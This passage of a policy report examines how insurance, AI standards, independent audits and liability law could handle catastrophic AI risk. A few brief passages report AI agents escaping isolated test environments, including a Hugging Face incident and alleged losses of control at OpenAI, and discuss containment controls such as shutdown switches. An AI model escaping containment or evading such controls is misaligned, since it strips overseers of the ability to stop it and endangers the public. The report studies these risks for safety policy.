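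That could change quickly. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites an estimate that Verisk's forms underpin about 82% of American property and casualty policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, has seen more and more insurers file to use the forms. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has a financial interest in opposing exclusions because it earns its money by arranging cover. It has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to look elsewhere if they do.

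Counts of what insurers cover vary widely with the method. An Aon chart described by CSIS compares 14 AI risks with eight ordinary types of corporate policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 products and exclusions and found a public position in 461 of the 1,430 combinations, of which 53% were affirmative, 28% silent and 20% excluded.

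The two results conflict less than they seem to. Aon's chart leaves out specialist AI products and counts a policy as excluding risks that it was never meant to cover. Leung and colleagues include specialist products and count a threat as covered if a product's public description names it, so they call their affirmative share an upper bound. They also coded Verisk's exclusions as applying to only three threats, although they expect the wording to reach many more. Relying on public descriptions and coding the exclusions narrowly both make cover look broader than policyholders may find it.

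RAND examined AI incidents, lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. The filings come from the "admitted" market, where state regulators review an insurer's forms. Insurers often sell cover for new and unusual risks outside that market, so the filings could miss some of the cover most relevant to catastrophes.

### What businesses and frontier developers can buy

Only a few firms sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re's aiSure, which dates from 2018, pays if a model performs below an agreed standard. Leung and colleagues list limits of $25 million for the specialist Armilla, which started selling AI liability insurance in April 2025, and $50 million for AIUC. Testudo, another specialist, began underwriting in January 2026. CSIS finds that such products generally cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. It also notes that the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven existing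 types of policy in June. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial".

At these limits, a developer that wanted $1 billion in cover would have to persuade twenty insurers to provide $50 million each. The contracts can also exclude the most serious failures. Bloomberg Law describes some policies that cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the customer cannot explain. A frontier developer would struggle to claim under the second kind, because nobody can fully explain how its models produce their answers.

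Some frontier developers have obtained more cover. CSIS cites an October 2025 report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through Aon. That is six times Munich Re's limit, but less than a third of the three state laws' $1 billion threshold for catastrophic property losses.

Anthropic warned in its October 2026 stock market prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that insurance had not fully covered the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that its directors' and officers' insurance, which protects executives from personal liability, was becoming more expensive.

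Companies put warnings in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so this warning is weak evidence of what insurers would offer. It also does not distinguish a shortage of money ("capacity") from a shortage of knowledge ("expertise").

Estimates of the possible losses come largely from firms that sell the cover. Insurers specializing in AI told reporters that the largest developers face potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. AIUC estimates that a catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, and trillions in wider economic harm if insurers withdrew and investors panicked. No tested loss model supports these estimates, though they could be right.

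### Can model tests replace claims history?

Specialist insurers try to make up for missing claims data with tests of AI systems. Armilla draws on more than 500 system evaluations, and AIUC puts systems through thousands of simulated attacks before it insures them, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. Gallagher Re argued in June 2026 that the most commonly used tests are unsuitable for this.

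Risk & Insurance summarizes the argument that most benchmarks measure how well a model performs on a fixed set of questions, while an insurer wants to know how often it causes losses. A model can score well and still misread an instruction in a way that gets its user sued. Developers also increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. The best models score too close to full marks to tell apart. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, scores about 98% on one programming test. No fixed test can include every input a deployed system might receive.

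Restricted release also makes pricing harder. Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so most outsiders could not test it. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, quotes Gallagher Re's Ed Pocock as saying that insurers without independent access could end up loading for uncertainty instead of actual risk, which is the same ambiguity loading. Independent testing does not require public release, since the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated Mythos, according to Gallagher Re. Insurers would still need to see the results and know how they relate to losses.

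Gallagher Re also asks for better tests that use realistic inputs and deliberate attacks, and that continue as developers update their models. Pocock's objection therefore doesn't rule out using tests in place of claims history. Joerg Proeve writes in Insurance Thought Leadership that insurers lack a proven way to get from a test result to the frequency of losses, then to their size, and finally to the total across many policies. He has seen no public demonstration of one.

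Such a chain is easy to imagine for everyday losses. Suppose testers give an AI agent 10,000 realistic invoices and it wrongly pays 20 of them. A customer that processes 100,000 invoices a year could expect about 200 wrong payments, or a loss of $400,000 at $2,000 each. If real fraudsters were twice as successful as the testers, the loss would be $800,000. The insurer could survive that mistake and correct its price after a year of claims.

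The same method doesn't work for catastrophes. If 10,000 test runs produce no catastrophe, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. For a model that does a million tasks a year, that limit would allow up to 300 catastrophes a year. To show that the yearly probability was below 1 in 1,000, testers would need around 3 billion runs that resembled real use and produced no catastrophe, which would cost $3 billion at $1 a run.

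Testers can get further by measuring the steps that lead to a disaster. For instance, the rate at which agents escape a test environment could serve as a key risk indicator, a measurable quantity that helps estimate one part of a risk model. Someone still has to estimate how often an escape becomes a catastrophe. California alleges about 80 losses of control at OpenAI. Even if none was catastrophic, by the same rule the chance that the next one will be could be almost 4%. A more capable model could also do more damage after an escape.

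An insurer that evaluates a system and then sells cover for it has a commercial reason to pass it, although it loses money if its evaluation is wrong. Insurance Thought Leadership recommends an independent body between insurers and customers, similar to a credit rating agency. Proeve adds that insurers may prefer not to examine systems too closely, because an insurer that finds a weakness and does nothing about it could be sued.

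### Are missing models the real obstacle?

Insurers evidently accept small or carefully limited risks without a risk model, so missing models alone do not explain the lack of cover. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, technology companies can buy standard professional liability policies with an AI endorsement, priced on revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims, and the insurers do not assess the AI separately. Nuclear insurers also began selling cover with very little accident history.

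Scarce capital explains the low limits better, but capital is scarce only for some AI-related risks. Insurers commit very little to harm that AI models might cause, yet Hindustan Times reports that they are racing to cover AI data centres, which Aon calls "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity". CSIS says that a large company can buy billions of dollars of cover for established risks such as property damage.

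However, a data centre differs from an AI model in several ways. An insurer can inspect a data centre and set an upper limit on its value, and a fire at one in Virginia does not cause a fire at another in Texas. The comparison shows that insurers choose where to put their capital, but not which of these differences decides the choice. The premium calculation suggests that the independence of losses matters a great deal, since related losses force an insurer to hold far more capital for each policy.

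Hidden information is also a problem, but insurers could reduce some of it by asking customers about their AI use. CSIS quotes a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, which found that underwriters currently collect "little data on AI usage". In the Geneva Association's customer survey, heavy users of generative AI and firms that had already had serious incidents tended to show more interest in buying cover, which is some evidence of adverse selection. These firms could simply understand the danger better, but they may also be more expensive to insure.

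Yet the insurers that examine AI systems most closely, including Munich Re and AIUC, still limit cover to about $50 million. If hidden information were the only obstacle, they would probably offer much more after an inspection. AIUC relies on other insurers' capital, so its limit may partly reflect their caution. Developers may also be less willing to share information if disclosure puts their cover at risk. David Sacks, a member of a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes use a safety problem reported internally to deny directors' and officers' cover.

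Losses are much harder to insure when responsibility for them is unclear, and clearer liability rules would help, according to Homeland Security News Wire's account of a study by Martin Eling. But legal uncertainty apparently does not prevent insurers from offering cover at low limits. RAND finds that AI lawsuits concentrate on intellectual property, where courts are still working out the rules. Yet Leung and colleagues find nine products that publicly claim to cover intellectual property infringement, tied for the most of any threat in their study.

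Surveys suggest strong demand for AI cover, but companies that want cover for a chatbot's mistakes may not want to pay for catastrophe cover. The Geneva Association asked 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries, and more than 90% saw a need for AI cover. Over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it, but for a firm with a $50,000 premium, a 10% increase is only $5,000.

Frontier developers may want large policies even less. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. A company with that much money could pay a $1 billion loss with less than 1% of it, so it has little reason to spend $112 million a year on a policy with an expected payout of $1 million. It could not fully cover a loss of several hundred billion dollars, but Shavell's analysis of judgment-proof companies predicts that its shareholders have little reason to insure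 the part it could not pay.

Contracts further reduce demand for cover. OpenAI's standard business terms generally limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months, according to CSIS, so customers would probably bear most of the loss in the earlier example of a $3 billion outage. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of Testudo, says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if it existed. He sells AI insurance, though, and no published offer has tested his claim.

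| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing models | Nobody has publicly linked test results to losses | Insurers sell small policies without assessing the AI | Whether limits rise when an insurer gets a credible probability |
| Scarce capital | Twenty insurers at today's top limits would be needed for $1 billion | The same industry is competing to insure AI data centres | Whether limits rise when someone else takes losses that hit many customers |
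| Unclear law | Eling finds losses with unclear responsibility hard to insure | Several products cover unsettled copyright risks | Changes in price and limits after a law or ruling settles who pays |
| Weak demand | Large developers can pay ordinary losses themselves | Most surveyed businesses want AI cover | Whether developers accept a real offer of $1 billion of cover |
| Hidden information | Underwriters collect little data on how customers use AI | Insurers that inspect systems still offer low limits | Whether limits rise after an independent audit |

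For ordinary business losses, the main obstacles to insurance seem to be hidden information and a lack of good tests, and insurers can reduce both by starting with small amounts of cover. For losses in the billions, the capital an insurer must hold against related claims seems to matter more than the exact probability of one claim. Weak demand from developers may matter just as much, since lower premiums would help little if developers still didn't buy cover.

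A version of Kunreuther's surveys could separate some of these explanations. Researchers would ask several groups of underwriters to quote for the same $1 billion policy, changing one fact for each group. They would tell one group that the probability of a loss was 1 in 1,000, and another that a government would pay every claim after the first if several customers suffered losses from the same cause. They would give a third group full access to an independent audit, and tell a fourth that a statute stated exactly when the developer must pay. Each underwriter would give both a premium and the highest limit they would accept, because a survey of premiums alone would not show a refusal to cover more than $50 million at any price.

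## Setting standards and audits without a measured risk

One group of underwriters in that survey would receive an independent audit of the developer. Someone would first have to decide what the auditor should check and what result counts as a pass. Technical standards settle both questions for fuses and fire sprinklers. AI standards give a good deal of detail on what to check, but much less on what counts as safe enough.

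### What insurers and courts get from a standard

An underwriter who assesses every AI system from scratch has to find experts, choose tests and interpret the results. A recognized certificate replaces some of that work and makes applicants easier to compare. Trout and colleagues add that a standard can set a minimum below which no insurer should offer cover, and that an insurer can have grounds to refuse a claim if a certificate has lapsed or been misrepresented.

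Cyber insurers already use security requirements in this way. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had wrongly claimed to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

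This protects insurers better than it protects victims. If the same lapse by a developer caused a catastrophe and cancelled its $1 billion of cover, the victims could go unpaid. A law could instead require the insurer to pay the victims first and let it recover the money from the developer, as British law often does with compulsory car insurance.

Standards also help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. A single ruling can change the care expected of every policyholder at once, and Trout and colleagues think a widely used standard would make such rulings more predictable. American courts rarely refer to ISO 27001, an international security standard, and more often use a free framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A certificate of compliance would almost never decide a negligence case by itself, because the court would still weigh the cost of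 further precautions against their benefits. But the records supporting the certificate could help an insurer defend its customer.

Standards and audits are worth much more if certified systems cause fewer losses. Suppose 1,000 uncertified businesses each have a 5% yearly chance of a $200,000 AI claim, and 1,000 certified ones each have a 3% chance. An insurer covering both groups would expect about 50 claims a year from the first and 30 from the second, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. After checking that careful businesses weren't simply more likely to seek certification, it could charge each certified business $4,000 less a year.

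The same comparison would not work for catastrophes because they are too rare. If ten developers each had a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing one, certification that halved that chance would prevent an average of one catastrophe every 200 years.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Aviation regulators limit the risk itself. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log that many hours.

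Regulators derived the figure partly from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's own systems, or one per 10 million hours. They then guessed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowed rate equally among them.

Aircraft engineers measure how often individual parts fail and use those rates to calculate how often a dangerous combination of failures will occur, so manufacturers don't have to fly a billion test hours. If two independent systems each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

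A risk calculation can still rest on a bad assumption. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly counteract a fault in the 737 MAX's automatic flight control software, and 346 people died in two crashes.

Frontier developers instead set thresholds for what their models can do. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then has to add safeguards before releasing it. Murray and colleagues object that capability is only the source of the risk. A capability test doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack, which targets they would choose or how the attack would cause harm.

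Two analysts who agree that a model has crossed the "High" threshold could still disagree about everything an insurer needs to set a premium.

| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks per year | 20 | 2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's help | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Average loss from a successful attack | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected annual loss | $200 million | $100,000 |

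The estimates differ by a factor of 2,000, and the test result is consistent with both. A liability insurer would also have to subtract the attacks that would have succeeded without the model and estimate how much of the remaining loss a court would make the developer pay.

Murray and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, propose a way to fill in such a table. They first estimate how attacks would go without AI, including the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage. Experts then estimate how those numbers change when a model reaches a given test score. A simulation draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a loss distribution. This could support a claim such as 90% confidence that annual damage will exceed $1 billion if a model scores above a certain level.

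Such a claim has the advantage of being testable. If the model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and none appeared, the modelers would know to revise it. But they acknowledge that there are few data on harm linked to AI, which makes their models hard to check. They have done most of their testing on cyberattacks, where losses are far more common than in biological terrorism.

Capability thresholds are still useful because a developer can test for them before release. A government could instead limit the risk itself, for instance by requiring the yearly chance of an AI disaster killing 1,000 people to stay below 1 in 10,000. That would make clearer how much danger society accepts, but no developer could currently prove that it complied. Insurers could also use a capability threshold without using it to set premiums. For instance, they could suspend cover when a model crosses the threshold,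 until somebody has checked the safeguards.

### Four AI standards

Trout and colleagues compare four standards and frameworks for AI. These differ in how much they leave to the organizations that use them, as their treatment of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) shows. AIUC-1 requires particular safeguards, such as filters that check whether source material supports an answer, and outside tests that the system must pass. NIST's guidance names the problem and recommends safeguards. STAR for AI has only a general control for invalid outputs. ISO 42001 does not mention hallucinations and leaves organizations to define their own checks.

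The table adds catastrophic harm, which is not one of the points on which Trout and colleagues compare the standards.

| Standard | Issuer and first release | What it requires | Pass mark for performance? | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization (unrelated to Verisk's ISO unit), 2023 | A management system with documented risk assessments and checks | No | Requires an assessment of effects on society, but sets no specific catastrophe controls |
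| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, 2023 | Nothing, since its recommendations are voluntary | No | Advises halting development or deployment while catastrophic risks are present; a later supplement lists help with weapons of mass destruction |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance, 2025 | Detailed security controls across the AI supply chain | No | Not its focus |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, 2025 | Detailed controls for AI agents used by businesses, with quarterly tests | Yes | Includes safeguards against catastrophic misuse, but no controls for the developers of underlying models |

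None of the four sets an acceptable yearly probability of catastrophe. NIST's framework explicitly leaves the tolerable level of risk to the organization using it.

AIUC has a commercial interest in this comparison, because it maintains AIUC-1 and benefits if insurers and their customers adopt it. Three of the report's authors work for AIUC. They disclose this, list some of AIUC-1's disadvantages and say that other co-authors reviewed the section. However, their choice of what to compare also matters, because AIUC-1 is the only one of the four that counts as performance-based, and the comparison does not rate how well any of them predicts claims. The oldest dates from 2023, so insurers have had little time to learn how well they do.

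Requiring a safeguard to meet a pass mark is better than only asking whether it exists. Trout and colleagues compare this to measuring a car's braking distance instead of checking that it has brakes. But suppose an agent passes by blocking 98% of simulated attacks. If each real attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

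Standards writers also have to choose between keeping up with the technology and keeping their requirements stable. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, while ISO 42001 will probably go about five years between revisions. Infrequent revisions can leave auditors checking for last year's attacks or relying on vague phrases like "best practices". Frequent revisions make it harder to learn from insurance claims, because a business that had a loss this year may have certified against requirements that no longer exist.

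### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest test of whether insurers can make a changing digital technology safer. Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance law scholar, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that liability and insurance have done little to improve companies' cybersecurity. They argue that policymakers should therefore not rely on them to make AI safer. Cyber insurers have struggled to get reliable evidence of which safeguards prevent losses, especially as attackers keep changing their methods.

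Lawsuits can make that evidence harder to get. Schwarcz and Wolff conducted an earlier study with Daniel Woods, based on more than 60 interviews and two surveys. They found that lawyers often direct the investigation after a breach to keep its findings confidential in court. Some tell investigators not to write a full report or recommend improvements. The company and its insurer then learn less from the attack. An AI developer facing claims over a catastrophe would have even more reason to keep such a report out of court.

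Insurers tightened their requirements after ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, and many began to insist on multi-factor authentication. In 2023 Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh, published a comparison of companies' security questionnaires with their claims. Companies that had hardened their systems, for example by disabling services they did not need, were about six times less likely to have a cyber incident. Companies that used multi-factor authentication were just 1.4 times less likely to have one, and only if they applied it to all remote logins, administrator accounts and sensitive data.

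The study shows only a correlation. It relied on companies' own answers, and a company that hardens its systems probably takes other precautions too. But AI standards need this kind of evidence, and insurers could produce it for everyday AI losses once they have enough claims. The study also suggests that the safeguard insurers have emphasized may not be the one most closely linked to fewer losses.

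Trout and colleagues think insurers have good reasons to help write AI standards because they pay for the harm, but add that this depends on how well liability law works. It also depends on the policy limit. An insurer with a $50 million limit has little financial reason to prevent a $50 million loss from growing to $5 billion. If it can exclude the loss altogether, rewording the policy is usually cheaper than researching a safeguard.

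### Underwriters Laboratories

Insurers had more success with electricity. Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 in response to fires from new electrical equipment. UL wrote safety standards, tested products and certified those that passed. Insurers and large buyers came to expect its mark, though the law did not require it. Building and electrical codes later required certain products to be certified by UL or another approved laboratory.

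A modern example is the arc-fault circuit interrupter, a device that cuts the power when damaged wiring produces sparks. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and issued a standard in 1996, and the US electrical code added a requirement in 1999. Engineers at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Trout and colleagues report that residential fires involving electrical failures fell about 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to some 46,000 in 2019. It is unclear how much the devices contributed, since the first requirement covered only bedrooms in new homes and took effect in 2002.

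Electrical fires resemble ordinary AI failures more than AI catastrophes. They are common enough for their rate to be measured, and each usually damages only one building. A laboratory can test a cable by overloading it, and the next cable from the same production line will behave in much the same way. An AI catastrophe might happen once or never, affect thousands of organizations at the same time, and involve an attacker who has studied the test. AI products also change faster than electrical ones, and the four years from UL's investigation to the code requirement are roughly as long as ChatGPT has existed.

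The comparison works better for equipment that limits damage regardless of what caused the fault. A circuit breaker cuts the current whether the problem is a chewed cable or a faulty kettle. Similar controls for AI agents include hard spending limits, restricted network access and a shutdown switch that the agent cannot reach. Trout and colleagues suggest circuit breakers for whole populations of agents, which would slow or isolate them if they behaved abnormally, much as stock exchanges halt trading.

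Testers could set pass marks for some of these controls without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them, which shows why the controls are worth testing. A laboratory would have to keep repeating the tests, because a new model might escape isolation that contained the previous one.

### Independent audits in California and Illinois

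California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to be audited. Under SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the state designates "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The state has until January 1, 2028 to publish the criteria. A developer may pay such an organization at market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

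Earlier versions of the bill would have done more than the final law. One would have had private bodies certify that developers exercised "heightened care", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The law firm Pillsbury said certification might give developers an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff's allegations are true. A later version referred to an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not include one.

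Under SB 813 as signed, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. Failure to follow such a standard does not by itself make anyone liable. Courts must therefore decide how much an audit proves, much as they probably would without the law. A complete defence would have made liability insurance cheaper, but partly because victims would have borne the loss.

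The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed the bill. It objected that the bill did not explain how the state would "identify" a standard, and that companies could feel forced to buy voluntary audits in case they were sued. It wanted the law to say that the absence of an audit could not by itself prove negligence, but the final text does not say this. It also objected that the bill required no minimum experience or accreditation for auditors. The Alliance's members have an interest in avoiding extra obligations, but this last objection matters to insurers too, because a state designation could make a weak audit look credible.

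The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must open a public registry of auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date unregistered auditors cannot sell or conduct audits of compliance with state AI law. Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and cannot seek a job with a company while auditing it. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules.

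From 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says California and New York have no equivalent requirement. The first Illinois audits could take place a year before California's registry has to open.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days. Cooley warns that regulators and plaintiffs could use the findings as evidence, and advises developers to consider how legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications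 with lawyers confidential, applies to the audit. If developers respond as companies did after cyber breaches, auditors may get less candid records.

The engrossed bill from the Illinois General Assembly gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. For security reasons, the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. An insurer would see only the redacted report unless it made access to the full report a condition of coverage.

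### What an auditor can confirm

An Illinois auditor largely compares a developer's conduct with the developer's own safety framework. The act requires the framework to cover subjects such as cybersecurity and risks from internal use, but the developer chooses its capability thresholds. A company that promises demanding tests and skips one could get a worse report than one that promises little and keeps its promises. The penalty for breaking a promise, which has the same maximum as in New York, could make developers more cautious about what they promise.

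Financial audits have a similar limit. An accountant can confirm that a company's accounts follow accounting rules without promising that the company will survive. Investors still value the audit because they know the rules and can use the figures to judge the company themselves. But insurers have no agreed way to estimate losses from an AI audit's findings.

| Possible statement by an auditor | What it would take | Can an auditor make it now? |
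|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the tests it promised | Records and interviews | Yes |
| The safeguards stopped 980 of 1,000 simulated attacks | Repeating the tests | Yes, for that model and those attacks |
| The model is below the developer's capability threshold | Test results and expert judgment | Yes, unless the threshold is vague or the model can do more than the tests revealed |
| The threshold is low enough | A view on how capability leads to harm | Only as an opinion |
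| The yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 | A tested risk model | No |
| The risk is acceptable | A limit set by someone with authority, and a tested risk model | No |

The first two statements could still justify changing a policy's terms. An insurer might refuse to cover a developer that skipped its tests, or offer a higher limit to one whose isolation controls withstood repeated attacks. It would use the audit to choose customers and enforce precautions, even though it could not calculate how much those precautions reduced the risk.

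A legislature could set an acceptable level of risk before anyone knew how to measure the risk, because the choice depends partly on how much danger people should tolerate in return for AI's benefits. But until a tested risk model existed, an auditor asked to certify compliance could only report the developer's estimate, the evidence behind it and how far other experts disagreed.

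## Deciding who pays under liability law

A court hearing claims after an AI catastrophe would get much the same evidence as that auditor: the developer's estimate of the risk, the data behind it and other experts' objections. The auditor could just report the disagreement, but the court would have to decide who pays. Some liability rules let a court decide without knowing how likely the harm was, but then an insurer, a developer or a legislature needs to know that instead.

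The table compares the two ordinary rules with two proposals for catastrophic AI risk. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, for accidents that could have been far worse. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes capped liability for developers, backed by compulsory insurance.

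| Rule | Figure needed | Who needs it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | How much a precaution would have reduced the probability of harm | The court | After the harm |
| Strict liability | The probability and size of the harm | The developer and its insurer | Before the harm |
| Weil's punitive damages | The probability and size of a catastrophe that did not happen, and the probability of the smaller accident that did | The court | After the smaller accident |
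| Trout's capped liability | The cap, the minimum cover and the premium | The legislature sets the first two, the insurer the third | Before the harm |

### A $50 million precaution

Suppose a frontier developer declined to spend $50 million on a precaution, and a $100 billion loss followed. Under the Hand formula, the developer was negligent if the precaution's expected benefit exceeded its cost. If the precaution would have reduced the probability of the loss by 1 in 100,000, its expected benefit was $1 million and skipping it was reasonable, but if the reduction was 1 in 1,000, the benefit was $100 million and skipping it was negligent. The benefit equals the cost at a reduction of 1 in 2,000, and nobody could establish whether the true figure was above or below that. The reduction in probability is even harder to estimate than the probability itself, because it also depends on how well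 the precaution works.

This uncertainty does not affect every precaution. If the experts' estimates run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a precaution costing less than $1 million was worth taking under every estimate, and one costing more than $100 million was not worth taking under any. Simple controls such as spending limits for agents may well be cheap enough that the experts' disagreement does not matter.

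After a loss, the court also has evidence that no insurer had beforehand, which is that the loss occurred. If two equally credible experts had put its chance at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, its occurrence makes the first estimate 100 times more plausible than the second. Jurors are supposed to ignore this evidence, because they have to judge the developer by what it could have known at the time. People find that difficult, which adds to the developer's risk of losing the case.

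In practice, juries rarely calculate anything. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites California's standard instruction, which asks jurors how a reasonably careful person would have acted. They can answer by looking at what other developers did or whether managers overruled safety staff. For example, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly. A jury could decide that dispute without estimating any probability, but an insurer would find it hard to predict the verdict.

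Negligence also requires a foreseeable risk. Ramakrishnan quotes Weil's argument that negligence fails for "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", because a court cannot name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan has found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

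The reply is convincing for dangers that developers already discuss. But a court would still have to decide how much remaining risk is too much, and AI developers don't have the kind of trial results and injury reports that drug companies can use to show how much risk remains.

Ramakrishnan would make such cases easier to bring. If a model did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it, or clearly violated people's expectations of safety, he would let the jury infer negligence from that behaviour alone. The break-in at Hugging Face might then be enough evidence of negligence, without any estimate of how likely the break-in was.

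### Proving what caused the harm

Victims must also show that the developer probably caused their loss. When attackers use AI, this depends on uplift, the increase in an attacker's success, speed or number of attempts from AI assistance. Suppose a group has a 4% chance of success on its own and a 6% chance with the model. If the attack succeeds, there is a one-in-three chance that it would have failed without the model, so the victims would normally lose. If the model had raised the group's chance to 12%, that figure would be two in three, and the victims could recover their full loss. An estimate of uplift could therefore determine who wins a lawsuit as well as the size of a premium.

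In a negligence case, victims must prove that both the developer's model and its carelessness caused the harm. If the developer skipped a safety test, for example, victims must show that the test would have led it to fix or withhold the model. Weil thinks AI models are too opaque for victims to prove this, and prefers strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules of proof, as they did for asbestos, when those rules would otherwise defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In 1998 a federal appeals court ruled that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it.

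A developer can also influence how much evidence exists. If it runs a model on its own servers, it can log what users do with it. If it publishes the weights instead, the victims of a cyberattack may never be able to prove which model the attackers used. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would therefore reward the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, the developer would have to weigh the advantage of being harder to trace against the risk that a jury would consider the release careless.

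He also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. Test results can help victims prove causation and show that the developer knew of the danger, which makes punitive damages possible. Risk modellers need this information, so liability could prolong the shortage of data that makes insurance difficult.

As a partial remedy, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against liable developers that failed to look for or disclose the harm, or that hired no independent evaluators. Legislatures could also penalize a developer for omitting a precaution that a comparable company used. A court could apply the last rule by comparing two companies' practices, without estimating a probability, but the rule would have no effect if every company had skipped the same precaution.

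### Strict liability and insolvency

Under strict liability, the court no longer has to ask whether the $50 million precaution was worthwhile, but it still has to decide whether the activity is abnormally dangerous. In the United States, that depends partly on how serious a risk remains even with reasonable care. In an essay for Noema, Weil compares frontier AI development to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite.

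Ramakrishnan doubts that American courts would agree, because they usually apply this rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. He also sees no clear line between a model that can attack power stations by itself, one that finds flaws in sophisticated code and one that finds flaws in simple code. They differ mainly in how likely they are to cause serious harm, so drawing a line would still require a rough estimate of the missing probability.

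Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a model's security advice is worth $500 million a year to society, of which the developer earns $20 million, and it helps criminals cause $60 million of harm a year. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $40 million a year and withdraw the feature, and society would lose a net $440 million a year. Weil would address this by subsidizing the benefits, but Ramakrishnan thinks governments could not realistically match subsidies to individual capabilities.

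Strict liability also has little effect on a developer that could not pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets choosing between three safety programmes that reduce the chance of a $200 billion disaster by different amounts. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Programme cost plus expected harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
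|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
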